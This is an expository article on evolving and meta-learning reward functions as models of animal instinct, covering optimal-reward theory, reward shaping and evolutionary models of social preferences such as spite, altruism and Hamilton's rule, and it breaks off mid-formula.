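# Evolving and meta-learning reward functions as models of instinct

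## What a reward function is and how evolution could write one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a reward function is the rule that turns what an agent observes into a number, which the agent learns by trial and error to make larger. Animals learn in a comparable way, and what they find rewarding is usually explained by natural selection. On this account, sugar tastes good and burns hurt because ancestors who felt that way left more offspring. Since the early 1990s, researchers have imitated this process on computers with two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent learns during its life under a given reward function, while a slower outer search changes the reward function according to how well the agents that learn from it fare. The resulting reward functions are candidate models of instinct, meaning here the drives an animal has before it has learned anything.

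### Reward, value and policy

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains how animals learn from reward using the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese. With a few details added, the example also illustrates most of the terms needed here. The part of the mouse that learns is the agent. What it senses at a given moment (the sound, the dark cupboard, its own hunger) is the state. Running to the cupboard and staying in the nest are actions, and the rule that links states to actions is the policy. Suppose that eating cheese yields a reward of 1 and everything else yields 0. The mouse's task is then to find a policy that gets as much future reward as possible. Most versions of the theory discount later reward, counting it for less than earlier reward.

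Cheese is rare, and a mouse that learned only at the moment of eating would learn slowly. Many learning algorithms therefore keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. This estimate is the state's value, written V. After each step the algorithm compares what it expected with what it got:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the mouse was in, s′ the state it has reached, r the reward received in between, and δ the prediction error (the formula omits discounting). At first the mouse expects nothing, so both values are 0. The cheese gives r = 1, the error is 1, and the algorithm raises the value of the sound. Once V(sound) has reached 1, cheese after the sound produces no error, so learning from it stops. If the mouse then hears the sound in a silent kitchen, whose value is 0, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 although no cheese has appeared yet, and the learning algorithm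 strengthens whatever the mouse did just before. De Font-Reaulx cites 1997 work by Schultz, Dayan and Montague that matched the activity of dopamine neurons to this error.

Psychologists call the cheese a primary reward and the sound a secondary one. A primary reward works from birth through evolved mechanisms, while a secondary reward works only because the animal has learned that it predicts a primary one. In the theory, primary rewards belong to the reward function and secondary rewards to the value estimates.

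Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against equating the agent with the whole animal, because the agent is only the component that learns from reward, and the component that computes the reward is also inside the nervous system. The brain computes a reward signal from events in the world, such as a pat on the head. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe the difficulty this creates. A program learning to play a video game can read its reward directly from the score, but an animal has no score to read. The taste of an apple is one more sensation, and something in the animal has to count it as good. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and works out what follows, so it doesn't explain how the animal does this.

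### Why psychologists judged curiosity to be primary

In the 1940s, Clark Hull developed the most influential version of the idea that the primary rewards are a short list of bodily needs and that learning supplies all other motives. He held that hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain are primary drives, that any behaviour that reduces one of them becomes more likely, and that animals come to want everything else by association. On this account, a child explores because exploring has led to food or comfort before.

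Experiments on curiosity discredited this account. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review them in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. To explain this, he proposed that they have a drive to manipulate things.

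These findings alone show only that curiosity is strong. Learned motives can be strong too, since people sometimes skip lunch to earn money. Two other observations bear on whether curiosity is learned. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with being fed. The chance to explore also continues to motivate without being paired again with food or another primary reward, whereas a secondary reward normally fades, or "extinguishes", when the thing it predicts stops coming. The second observation is harder to reconcile with Hull's view, because it does not depend on guessing how much an infant could have learned in its first weeks. Singh and colleagues conclude that the weight of the evidence favours a motive built in by evolution.

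Psychologists disagreed about how to describe the motivation to explore, manipulate objects and be active. Some added a drive for each to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959, as Barto recounts, that these drives are unlike hunger. He argued that they don't arise from a deficit in the tissues, that no final act comparable to eating satisfies them, and that an animal may find it rewarding to have them aroused. He proposed instead one general urge to deal effectively with the environment. Both sides accepted that a primary reward does not have to correspond to a bodily need, and this matters more for the theory of reward functions than their disagreement.

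Intrinsic reward is reward for events, such as exploring, that do not themselves count as evolutionary success. Singh and colleagues argue that it differs from extrinsic reward only in degree. Eating is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but even sex only predicts having descendants.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

If selection favours whatever leaves descendants, one might expect it to have produced animals that want descendants and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that puzzle into a procedure that a computer can run. It needs a learning agent, a collection of environments, a set of possible reward functions, and a fitness function, which scores an entire lifetime. The procedure then goes as follows:

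1. Pick a reward function and install it in an agent that has learned nothing.
2. Place the agent in an environment drawn from the collection and let it learn for its whole life, guided only by that reward function.
3. Score the life with the fitness function. The agent never sees this score.
4. Repeat over many environments and average the scores.
5. Do the same for other reward functions and keep those whose learners scored best.

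Step 2 is the inner loop, which represents what an individual animal learns during its life. The other steps make up the outer loop, which represents natural selection acting on inherited drives over many generations. The "optimal" reward function is the best of the available candidates.

Evolution can build into the reward function what stays the same across worlds, and the agent has to learn what varies. Suppose that food is always inside closed boxes, but the boxes are in a different corner in each world. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes can help in every world, whereas rewarding it for going to the north-east corner would help in some and hurt in others. The agent therefore has to learn how to reach the boxes in its own world. Barto likewise says that natural selection can make animals find certain features of food sites rewarding if those features have stayed the same for many generations,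 but that each animal has to learn a particular location unless food was found there generation after generation.

One early result shows why anyone expects the procedure to discover drives. In a simulated world that Singh and colleagues built in 2009, an agent gained fitness only for time spent not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, so the outer loop had arrived at something like thirst.

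Most such experiments greatly simplify the outer loop. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions one after another and compared their average scores, a search that bears little resemblance to a population of animals. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation closer to biology, in which each agent inherits a reward function from a parent and learns during its life. Each agent's age and stored energy, rather than a central ranking, determine whether it dies or gives birth, so the rewards that spread should be those that make the population grow.

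### What the claim about instinct covers

Calling an evolved reward function a model of instinct implies that evolution determines what an animal finds rewarding, and that the animal learns during its life how to get it. This idea is attractive partly because the genes would have to specify so little. If they can make finding food feel good, they do not need to encode a plan for finding it in every possible landscape.

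Much of what people ordinarily call instinct is not part of a reward function. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, have described innate mechanisms that trigger fixed patterns of behaviour, and Barto acknowledges that these can move an animal to act without any learning. For example, a person pulls their hand back from a flame without first estimating the value of doing so. In the two-loop picture, such a reflex would belong to the policy or to the body, so a search that varies only the reward function cannot produce it.

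Reward also affects animals' behaviour in ways other than through learning. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats that were trained hungry and then tested when well fed slowed down at once, before they could have discovered that food was now less enjoyable. A learning model can reproduce this if it treats hunger as part of the state, but the result shows that a drive may act on behaviour without first changing what the animal has learned.

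The simplest models also leave out maturation. Singh and colleagues treat primary rewards as hard-wired from the start of the agent's life, but human sexual interest takes years to appear. A fixed rule could account for this delay if someone included the agent's age or hormone levels among its inputs. Culture is a larger omission, since an agent alone in a grid of squares has no parents and nobody to copy. Barto sets aside imitation, the help that adults give to children, and the sharing of intentions, while noting that all of them matter for development.

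Searching for the reward function with the highest fitness also simplifies evolution. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) points out that evolution does not only optimise fitness, since genes drift by chance, selection sometimes relaxes, and organisms escape competition by moving into new niches. A reward function that wins a search therefore shows what selection could favour under the stated conditions, but not that any real species evolved that way.

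### Reward as a return to balance

A rival tradition starts from the body. Animals have to keep temperature, blood sugar, hydration and much else within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and on this view reward is whatever brings these variables back towards their proper levels, or set points. Hull's theory already leaned on the idea. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it an exact form. Write hᵢ for the current level of the i-th bodily variable and hᵢ* for its set point. The drive D is a measure of how far the whole body is from where it should be:

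D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the levels together, and m and n are constants that shape the curve. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by an amount K, its reward is the drop in drive that it causes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall. One unit of food then gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal four units short, but only 1 − 0 = 1 to an animal one unit short. The formula therefore makes food more rewarding to hungrier animals without a separate rule. A meal that overshoots the set point can count as a punishment.

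Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with reward defined this way, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviations from the set points. The result depends on discounting because, without it, a later fall in drive can cancel any rise. Two policies that begin and end in the same bodily state would then earn the same total reward, even if one brings the animal close to death in between.

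The theory also explains some behaviour that simple correction of deficits does not. In an experiment the two authors reanalysed, animals received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections gradually stopped lowering the animals' temperature. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for staying near its set point learned the same response.

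This account is more informative than a bare number attached to cheese, because it explains why the reward changes from hour to hour. It still does not explain why the set point for human body temperature is near 37 degrees, or why the body regulates temperature at all. Hamidi and Deacon observe that homeostatic theories leave the origin of set points and drives to evolution. The formula is therefore best understood as one form a reward function can take, with set points and constants that an outer loop must fill in. It fits hunger well but curiosity badly, for the reasons White gave.

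Hamidi and Deacon also object to any scheme that adds all drives into one number. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive may work more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. In their example, an animal must gather food while keeping risk within the limit it needs to survive. Its best policy may be to choose at random, with even odds, whether to forage on each occasion. No single reward number, maximised on average, can represent a goal that requires this randomness.

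Juechems and Summerfield question the assumption that evolution fixes the rewards. They suggest that people acquire new set points during life, such as for financial stability or moral worth, and then work to reach them much as a thirsty animal seeks water. If that is right, some of what humans find rewarding in itself was never in the inherited reward function. De Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which the new goal was supposed to provide. He also objects to the view that only innate signals count. On that view, love and science are indirect ways of triggering the responses that food and sex trigger directly, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, just as signals from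 the retina are evidence about distance. Philosophers and neuroscientists have not settled which account is correct.

The disagreement is sharpest over social motives. Affection, guilt and a sense of fairness could be primary rewards like sweetness, habits learned because other people control the food, or goals that a culture hands down. Nested searches can test the first possibility, at least in outline, by checking whether such rewards appear when nobody has built them in. This raises three questions about the experiments. What rewards do the searches find beyond the hunger and curiosity of a lone forager? When the searches involve groups, do the rewards resemble human social drives, or do they produce cooperation by some other means? Does a reward function that served one kind of learner in one kind of world still work when the learner or the world changes?

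## The definition of an optimal reward function and its dependence on the learner

The two-loop procedure ranks reward functions by how well one particular agent performs when it learns from them. A reward function that greatly improves a short-sighted agent's performance may therefore do nothing for a better agent, or may make it perform much worse.

### The equation

In 2010 Singh and colleagues condensed the procedure into a single equation. Split into two lines, with the notation slightly rearranged, it reads:

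J(r) = 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

r* = arg max J(r), over all r in R

The first line gives each reward function r a score J(r), and the second picks the reward function with the highest score, r*.

The agent, A, is everything about the learner except its reward function: its algorithm, its memory, how quickly it revises its estimates and how often it acts at random. A(r) is the same agent with the reward function r.

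R is the set of permitted reward functions. The agent must be able to compute each of them from what it has sensed and done, and in practice the experimenter permits far fewer functions than this condition allows. In an experiment with boxes of food, for example, the reward could depend on the agent's hunger and on whether the boxes were open, but not on where the agent stood. A search over R cannot find a reward function that depends on thirst unless R includes one.

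P gives the probability of each environment E. Sorg points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) that a collection of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a random draw the agent can't see.

The history h is the record of everything the agent observed and did during its life. It varies even between lives in the same environment, because both the environment and the agent's exploration involve chance. 𝔼 is the average over environments and the histories that occur in them. Because only this average counts, the optimal reward function may do badly in some environments. If two environments are equally likely, a reward function whose learners score 50 in one and 10 in the other beats one whose learners score 25 in both.

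F is the fitness function. It can count offspring, meals or anything else, and it need not discount later events as the agent does. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the agents discounted reward by one per cent per step, while fitness counted a meal the same whenever it was eaten.

### Why the optimal reward never does worse

The fitness-based reward, written r_F, is the one whose payments over a life add up to that life's fitness. If fitness is the number of children, r_F pays 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues require R to contain r_F, and it follows at once that

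J(r*) ≥ J(r_F)

since the largest number in a list is at least as large as any other number in it. The result holds by definition and doesn't depend on any fact about animals or environments. Experiments can't confirm or refute it. They can show whether the inequality is strict, how large the gap is, and what the winning reward function pays for.

The guarantee is also narrow. It holds on average over P, not for each life, and only for the agent used in the search, so r* may not be optimal for a different agent. It also applies only to the true maximum, whereas a real search tries a limited number of candidates and estimates each score from a sample of lives. Singh and colleagues say their conclusions don't depend on finding the true maximum, only on finding reward functions that do better than others.

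A reward of 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise expresses the same goal as a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.01 otherwise, because over a life of fixed length both rank behaviours by the number of meals. But they can lead an agent to learn differently. If its value estimates start near zero and every hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores more. Singh and colleagues therefore compared their winning reward functions with the best one of this form. Comparing them only with the 1-and-0 version would have made the gain look much larger.

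### An unlimited learner gains nothing

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when the gap can be greater than zero. They wrote about a designer and an artificial agent, so the designer's goal takes the place of fitness, but the argument is the same.

Any agent's behaviour amounts to a rule that links each possible history to an action, and some rule has the highest expected fitness. An unlimited learner with the fitness-based reward will follow such a rule, because the reward it maximises adds up to fitness. A different reward function can at best lead it to an equally good rule, so J(r*) = J(r_F) for this learner. If some other reward function does raise an agent's fitness, the agent must have fallen short of the best rule under the fitness-based reward. Sorg and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and infer that changing the reward helps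 less as designers can build a wider range of agents.

An unlimited learner need not know which environment it is in, but it must weigh all the possibilities correctly and plan for what it may learn later. An algorithm that would find the best policy if it lived forever doesn't qualify as unlimited. Singh and colleagues note that such an algorithm could eventually do well with the plain fitness-based reward in an unchanging world, but that fitness accumulates over the whole life, including the early part when the learner still performs poorly. A short life therefore limits a learner, as a poor memory does.

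Singh and colleagues also quote a stronger conclusion about people from a 2006 analysis by Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better by caring only about its expected number of descendants than by also caring about eating and sex. An agent without that understanding does better if evolution has made these intermediate steps attractive in themselves.

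A gain from changing the reward thus shows that the learner is limited, but some limited learners gain nothing. When Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a simulated forager could plan, the gain disappeared at both extremes. The best planners didn't need a different reward, and an agent that couldn't plan acted at random whatever its reward was.

### Sticks, nuts and a workshop

An invented example, offered only as an illustration, shows how the same reward can help one agent and ruin another. An agent lives for 20 steps and on each step does one of these things:

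- It eats a berry, for fitness 1.
- It picks up a stick, for fitness 0. The stick lasts until the next step, when the agent can use it to crack a nut for fitness 3.
- It enters a workshop. Entering takes one unpaid step, and from then on the agent makes two sticks on every step. It can never leave, so it eats nothing more and gains no more fitness.

The reward is undiscounted and equals fitness plus a bonus w for each stick, so the workshop gives 2w per step. When w = 0, this is the fitness-based reward. To keep learning out of the calculation, we assume that the agents already know the reward for each action and differ only in how far ahead they look.

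A short-sighted agent compares only the rewards for the next step. At w = 0 a berry gives 1 and a stick gives 0, so the agent eats berries all its life and reaches fitness 20. At w = 1.2 a stick gives more than a berry. Once the agent holds a stick, a nut gives 3, more than any other option. The agent alternates between sticks and nuts, cracks ten nuts, and reaches fitness 30. It never enters the workshop, because the first step there gives no reward.

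A full planner compares total reward over whole lives. At w = 0, a stick and a nut together yield 3 while two berries yield 2, so the planner reaches a fitness of 30 without any bonus. At w = 1.2, alternating between sticks and nuts yields a total reward of 10 × 1.2 + 10 × 3 = 42, but the workshop yields 19 × 2.4 = 45.6, so the planner enters the workshop on its first step and ends with a fitness of 0.

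| Bonus per stick | Short-sighted agent | Full planner |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | berries, fitness 20 | sticks and nuts, fitness 30 |
| w = 1.05 | sticks and nuts, fitness 30 | sticks and nuts, fitness 30 |
| w = 1.2 | sticks and nuts, fitness 30 | workshop, fitness 0 |

The short-sighted agent prefers the stick to the berry only if w is above 1. The planner stays out of the workshop only if 30 + 10w exceeds 38w, that is, if w is below 30/28, or about 1.07. Only weights between these two limits raise the short-sighted agent to 30 without harming the planner.

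If an outer loop tested only short-sighted agents, differences in fitness would not keep its search inside that range. Every w between 1 and 3 gives these agents the same fitness of 30, so the search could as easily settle on 2 as on 1.05.

The range also shrinks as life gets longer. For a life of T steps, where T is even, the upper limit is 3T/(3T − 4). This is about 1.07 for 20 steps and 1.01 for 100, and it approaches 1 as T grows. At w = 1.05, the planner alternates in a life of 20 steps, because alternating yields a reward of 40.5 and the workshop 39.9. In a life of 30 steps, the workshop yields 60.9 and alternating 60.75, so the same planner with the same reward function chooses the workshop, and its fitness drops to 0.

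In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, the best reward function also changes with the length of life, this time for an agent that has to learn. In a small grid world, eating a worm was worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish was worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm past some barriers without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward function at each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Up to 25,000 steps, the agent with the best reward function lived almost entirely on worms. For much of that range, the best reward function punished eating fish heavily, because the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't live long enough to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function rewarded eating fish highly and punished eating worms. An agent with the designer's own goal as its reward, adjusted by the best constant, didn't switch to fishing until its lifetime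 reached about 40,000 steps. The best reward function for a learner can therefore rank two foods in the opposite order from fitness.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

The workshop causes harm because sticks give a reward every time and nothing later subtracts it. Engineers have often run into this problem. Sorg recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and added a small bonus for riding towards it. Because there was no matching penalty for riding away, the cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus on each lap.

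Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when it moves from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the potential is closeness to the goal and there is no discounting, the cyclist gains on the way in, loses the same amount on the way out, and makes nothing from a full circle.

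With discounting, the bonuses along a life are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. Over an endless life with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the agent started rather than on what it did. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of bonus can change the best policy.

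Such a bonus would fix the stick example. Let Φ be 1.2 while the agent holds a stick and 0 otherwise, including after death, with γ = 1. Picking up a stick then gives a reward of 1.2, which is still more than a berry gives. Cracking the nut uses up the stick, so it gives 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is also more than any alternative gives. In the workshop, the agent receives 1.2 once for having sticks, receives nothing for making more, and loses the 1.2 when it dies. Both agents alternate between getting a stick and cracking a nut, however long they live.

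Potentials may not always be the best choice for evolution or an engineer, because leaving the best policy unchanged helps only an agent that can reach it. These bonuses change little for two common kinds of algorithm. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a large class of agents that learn values, adding the bonuses is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which experience then overwrites. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) that, for algorithms that adjust the policy directly, the bonuses leave the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

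Intrinsic rewards, as psychologists use the term, are as permanent as hunger. Singh and colleagues argue that a limited agent sometimes needs this permanence. In one of their simulations, a foraging agent couldn't see food until it reached it, and after each meal new food appeared somewhere else. The agent planned thoroughly, but its model represented the state of the world by its current sensations alone, so it expected food where it had eaten before. With the fitness-based reward, it usually got stuck. It was already following the best policy under this mistaken model, and a potential-based bonus wouldn't have changed that policy. A reward for doing what it hadn't done recently changed the policy permanently, so the agent kept visiting the places where food might be.

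Agents that look only a few steps ahead have a related problem. Over a plan of d steps, the potential-based bonuses add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), so for a given starting point they affect the choice of plan only through its final state, in effect giving that state an estimated value. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) trace this remedy to Shannon's work of 1950. Sorg shows in a thesis that a search over reward functions can reproduce anything that end-of-plan values achieve and sometimes do better, and reports better play in several test environments, including the board game Othello. Sorg concludes that for some agents even the best potential-based reward is suboptimal.

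### Which errors a reward can correct

If the benefit of a reward depends on the agent's limitations, it would help to know which limitations a reward can make up for. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) approaches this question by treating learning as a planning problem. It uses the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, in which the state includes both where the agent is and everything it has observed so far. An action can then improve the agent's position, its knowledge, or both, and an ideal learner considers both when choosing actions.

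Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a sure reward of 21 on each step. Crawling to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten the bush is better. An ideal learner that cares enough about the future checks the bush, because it can stay there if the food is better and return to the weed for the rest of its life if it isn't. An ideal learner that discounts the future heavily stays on the weed. It may never find the best food, even though it behaves optimally given what it knows.

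Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation in two. Write V*(s, h) for the reward an ideal learner can expect from position s with experience h, and h₀ for having no experience yet. Then

V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀)

The bracket is the value of information, the amount by which experience has improved the learner's prospects from this position. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what the position would be worth to an ideal learner that had found out nothing. A real learner can misjudge either, and a reward can push its estimates back in the right direction:

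- Many common algorithms take no account of what information is worth. Rewards for novelty or for reaching rarely visited states make up for this.
- A learner may start out too pessimistic about promising positions. A reward for being close to the goal corrects that, as does a reward for keeping the ball in a football-playing robot.
- A learner may also be too optimistic about dangerous positions. Penalties for being surprised, or for bending a joint too far, make it more cautious.

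The same paper shows that a learner's total shortfall is the sum, over its choices, of the value it loses by taking the action it rates highest instead of the best one. A wrong estimate therefore causes no loss if the learner still rates the best action highest. In the stick example, the short-sighted agent undervalues holding a stick, and the bonus makes up for it, but the full planner already values sticks correctly, so a bonus of 1.2 introduces an error.

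A reward also misleads when it tracks the wrong quantity. An agent rewarded for meeting things it can't predict may sit in front of a television that changes channels at random, because each new picture is surprising even though none is useful. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may stare at a wall. Either reward could work well in a different environment. Avoiding surprise, for example, makes sense where the unpredictable parts of the world are dangerous.

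To limit the damage, Lidayan and colleagues extend potentials from positions to an agent's whole experience. The potential might be the number of different places visited so far, which rewards the agent for exploring but not for returning to the same place. They prove that adding a bonus based on such a potential preserves the ranking of the best learning algorithms. For an ordinary learner, they prove that the agent cannot settle on a policy that collects bonuses at the expense of the real reward, provided the potential never falls and has an upper limit. This proof covers only the policy the agent finally settles on, so an agent that dies before then may still lose real reward by chasing the bonus.

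Some errors lie in the learning rule rather than in the agent's estimates of the world. Many popular algorithms, for example, save effort by using a slightly wrong update formula. Gupta and colleagues built a two-level search, inspired by the optimal-reward equation, that adjusts a reward function according to how well the resulting policy serves the original goal. They proved that, if the reward function is flexible enough, some choice of reward and discount factor makes one of these faulty formulas produce the correct updates.

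Rewards can't make up for every limitation, however. In one version of the foraging world, Sorg and colleagues compared an agent with the best reward they could find to an agent that remembered which places it had checked since its last meal. The first agent's reward made it search persistently, but it still found less food than the agent with the better memory.

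## Mathematical models of which social preferences evolve

The foragers in the examples so far lived in worlds that did not react to their reward functions. In such a world, an unlimited learner gains nothing from any reward other than the fitness-based one. That can change when agents interact. Partners may treat an agent differently because of what it wants, and an agent with an unusual reward function may meet others like itself more often than it would by chance. In either case, a social drive can raise the fitness of even an agent that makes no mistakes.

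### The indirect evolutionary approach

Economists represent an agent's preferences as a function that gives a number to every combination of the agent's action and its partner's. The agent picks the action with the highest number, so the function serves as a reward function. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed explaining preferences by evolution instead of taking them as given, which economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach.

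*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews the models that followed. Each agent inherits its preferences and meets a partner. Each then chooses the action it likes best given what the other does, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium. The actions determine each agent's fitness, and preferences that lead to higher fitness become more common. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone has it, rare newcomers that behave differently have lower fitness on average.

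These models follow the two-loop procedure, but they assume that learning in the inner loop has already brought the agents to an equilibrium instead of simulating it. Their predictions therefore suit agents that learn well and live long, and may differ from the results of a simulation with slow learners.

One objection is that evolution could fix actions directly instead of shaping preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* models this choice with a penalty on complicated strategies. In a single game, selection favours a simple fixed action. Across many games, having a separate instruction for each one incurs a large penalty, and selection can favour caring about others because one preference applies to all of them. An outer loop that uses only one game may therefore create little selection pressure for a drive.

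### Visible and hidden preferences

Suppose one person offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second person refuses. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer, so the proposer makes a small one. Alger and Weibull (2012) point out in *Homo Moralis* that a proposer offers more to a responder who visibly dislikes unequal shares. This dislike earns the responder more money because it rarely has to lead to a refusal.

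Visible hostility can pay too. In an example of Alger's, two agents fish in the same lake. An agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in y has a fitness of

(10 − y/2)x − x²

Two agents that care only about their own fitness each choose a fishing effort of 4 and reach a fitness of 16. A spiteful newcomer values its own fitness minus half its partner's. Its selfish partner sees this, expects heavy fishing and cuts its own effort to 3.87. The newcomer chooses an effort of 4.52 and reaches a fitness of 16.02, so spite spreads while it is rare. But two spiteful agents reach only 14.81 each. If partners meet at random, these figures imply that spite loses its advantage once about 13 per cent of the population is spiteful.

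Changing one sign in the formula makes selection favor altruism instead. Fitness becomes (10 + y/2)x − x², so a partner's effort raises the return to one's own. Two agents that care only about their own fitness now reach 44.44 each. A newcomer that values its partner's fitness half as much as its own works harder, its partner responds by working harder too, and the newcomer reaches 44.47. Two such altruists reach 48 each, so this preference keeps its advantage as it spreads.

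*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its real payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined what survives when any preference can arise. If partners see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other common way of playing would make both players better off. Otherwise, newcomers who recognise one another could play the better way among themselves and the old way with everyone else. In the lake example, they would fish at 3.33 with each other and reach 16.67.

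If partners cannot see each other's preferences and meet at random, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, so agents must behave as if they cared only about their own fitness. When a spiteful newcomer comes to the lake, its partner now keeps fishing at 4 instead of cutting back. The newcomer fishes at 4.5 and gets a fitness of 15.75, less than the 16 it would have had by fishing at 4. Dekel and colleagues also found that even a slight chance of seeing a partner's preferences can destabilize some inefficient outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

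Simulated agents usually can't inspect each other's reward functions, but they can often learn how a particular partner behaves, which makes its preferences partly visible. A visible drive keeps its advantage only as long as it is hard to fake. An agent that only looked spiteful would lead its partner to fish at 3.87, then fish at 4.03 itself and get 16.26, which is more than a truly spiteful agent gets.

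### Hamilton's rule and the two thresholds for helping

Kindness can evolve even when preferences are hidden, if agents tend to meet their own type. A donation game shows how much of this assortment is needed. Each of two agents can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. If both help, each ends up with 2, and if neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each agent therefore does better by not helping, although both would be better off if both helped.

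Suppose that an agent's reward is its own payoff plus t times its partner's payoff. Helping changes this reward by

−1 + 3t

whatever the partner does. The agent helps if t is greater than 1/3. This is a threshold for the drive, and it settles how an agent with a given reward function behaves.

Whether the reward function spreads depends on the population. Let a fraction p of the agents be helpers, with t above 1/3, and let the rest be selfish, with t = 0. With probability r an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. (Here r stands for assortment, as it does in biology, and not for reward.) Average fitness is then

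helpers: −1 + 3[r + (1 − r)p]

selfish agents: 3(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 3r − 1. The share p cancels, so helpers do better than selfish agents whenever r > 1/3, whether helpers are rare or common. For a cost c and a benefit b, the condition is rb > c. William Hamilton published this rule in 1964, with r as the genetic relatedness between the two animals, and researchers have since tested it with simulated robots.

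Both thresholds equal 1/3 because both compare the same cost with the same benefit, but an agent can pass one without the other:

| Weight t | Assortment r | Behaviour | Fitness compared with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | helps | 0.7 lower |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | helps | 0.5 higher |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | does not help | no difference |

The last row could cause trouble for an outer loop that moves in small steps. Raising t from 0 to 0.2 does not change what the agents do, so fitness stays the same and the search cannot detect that a larger weight would help. Above the threshold, weights of 0.4 and 0.9 do equally well. If costs and benefits vary from one meeting to the next, however, selection should push the weight towards r. The agent helps when tb > c, but helping benefits its type when rb > c, so only an agent with t = r helps exactly when doing so benefits its type.

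Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested the drive threshold with agents that learn. They gave each of 64 agents a different string of six genes, with two variants of each gene. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff times h, the fraction of genes the two shared. The agents could tell their partners apart but could not see their partners' genes. They learned to cooperate with partners for whom h exceeded c/b, and they all learned to defect when the reward left out the partner's payoff. The researchers set the weights by hand and nothing evolved, so the result is not evidence about the population threshold.

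h also differs from r, which measures only similarity beyond what chance would give. Two strings picked at random from these 64 agree on half their genes on average. An agent that weighted strangers' payoffs by 1/2 would help them in the donation game, and selection would remove it in a population that mixes at random.

### Altruism or morality

An agent can help without caring about its partner's payoff. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, the published version of their paper, placed few restrictions on what agents might want and asked which preferences are stable when partners cannot see them but tend to meet their own type. They arrived at a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality:

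u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

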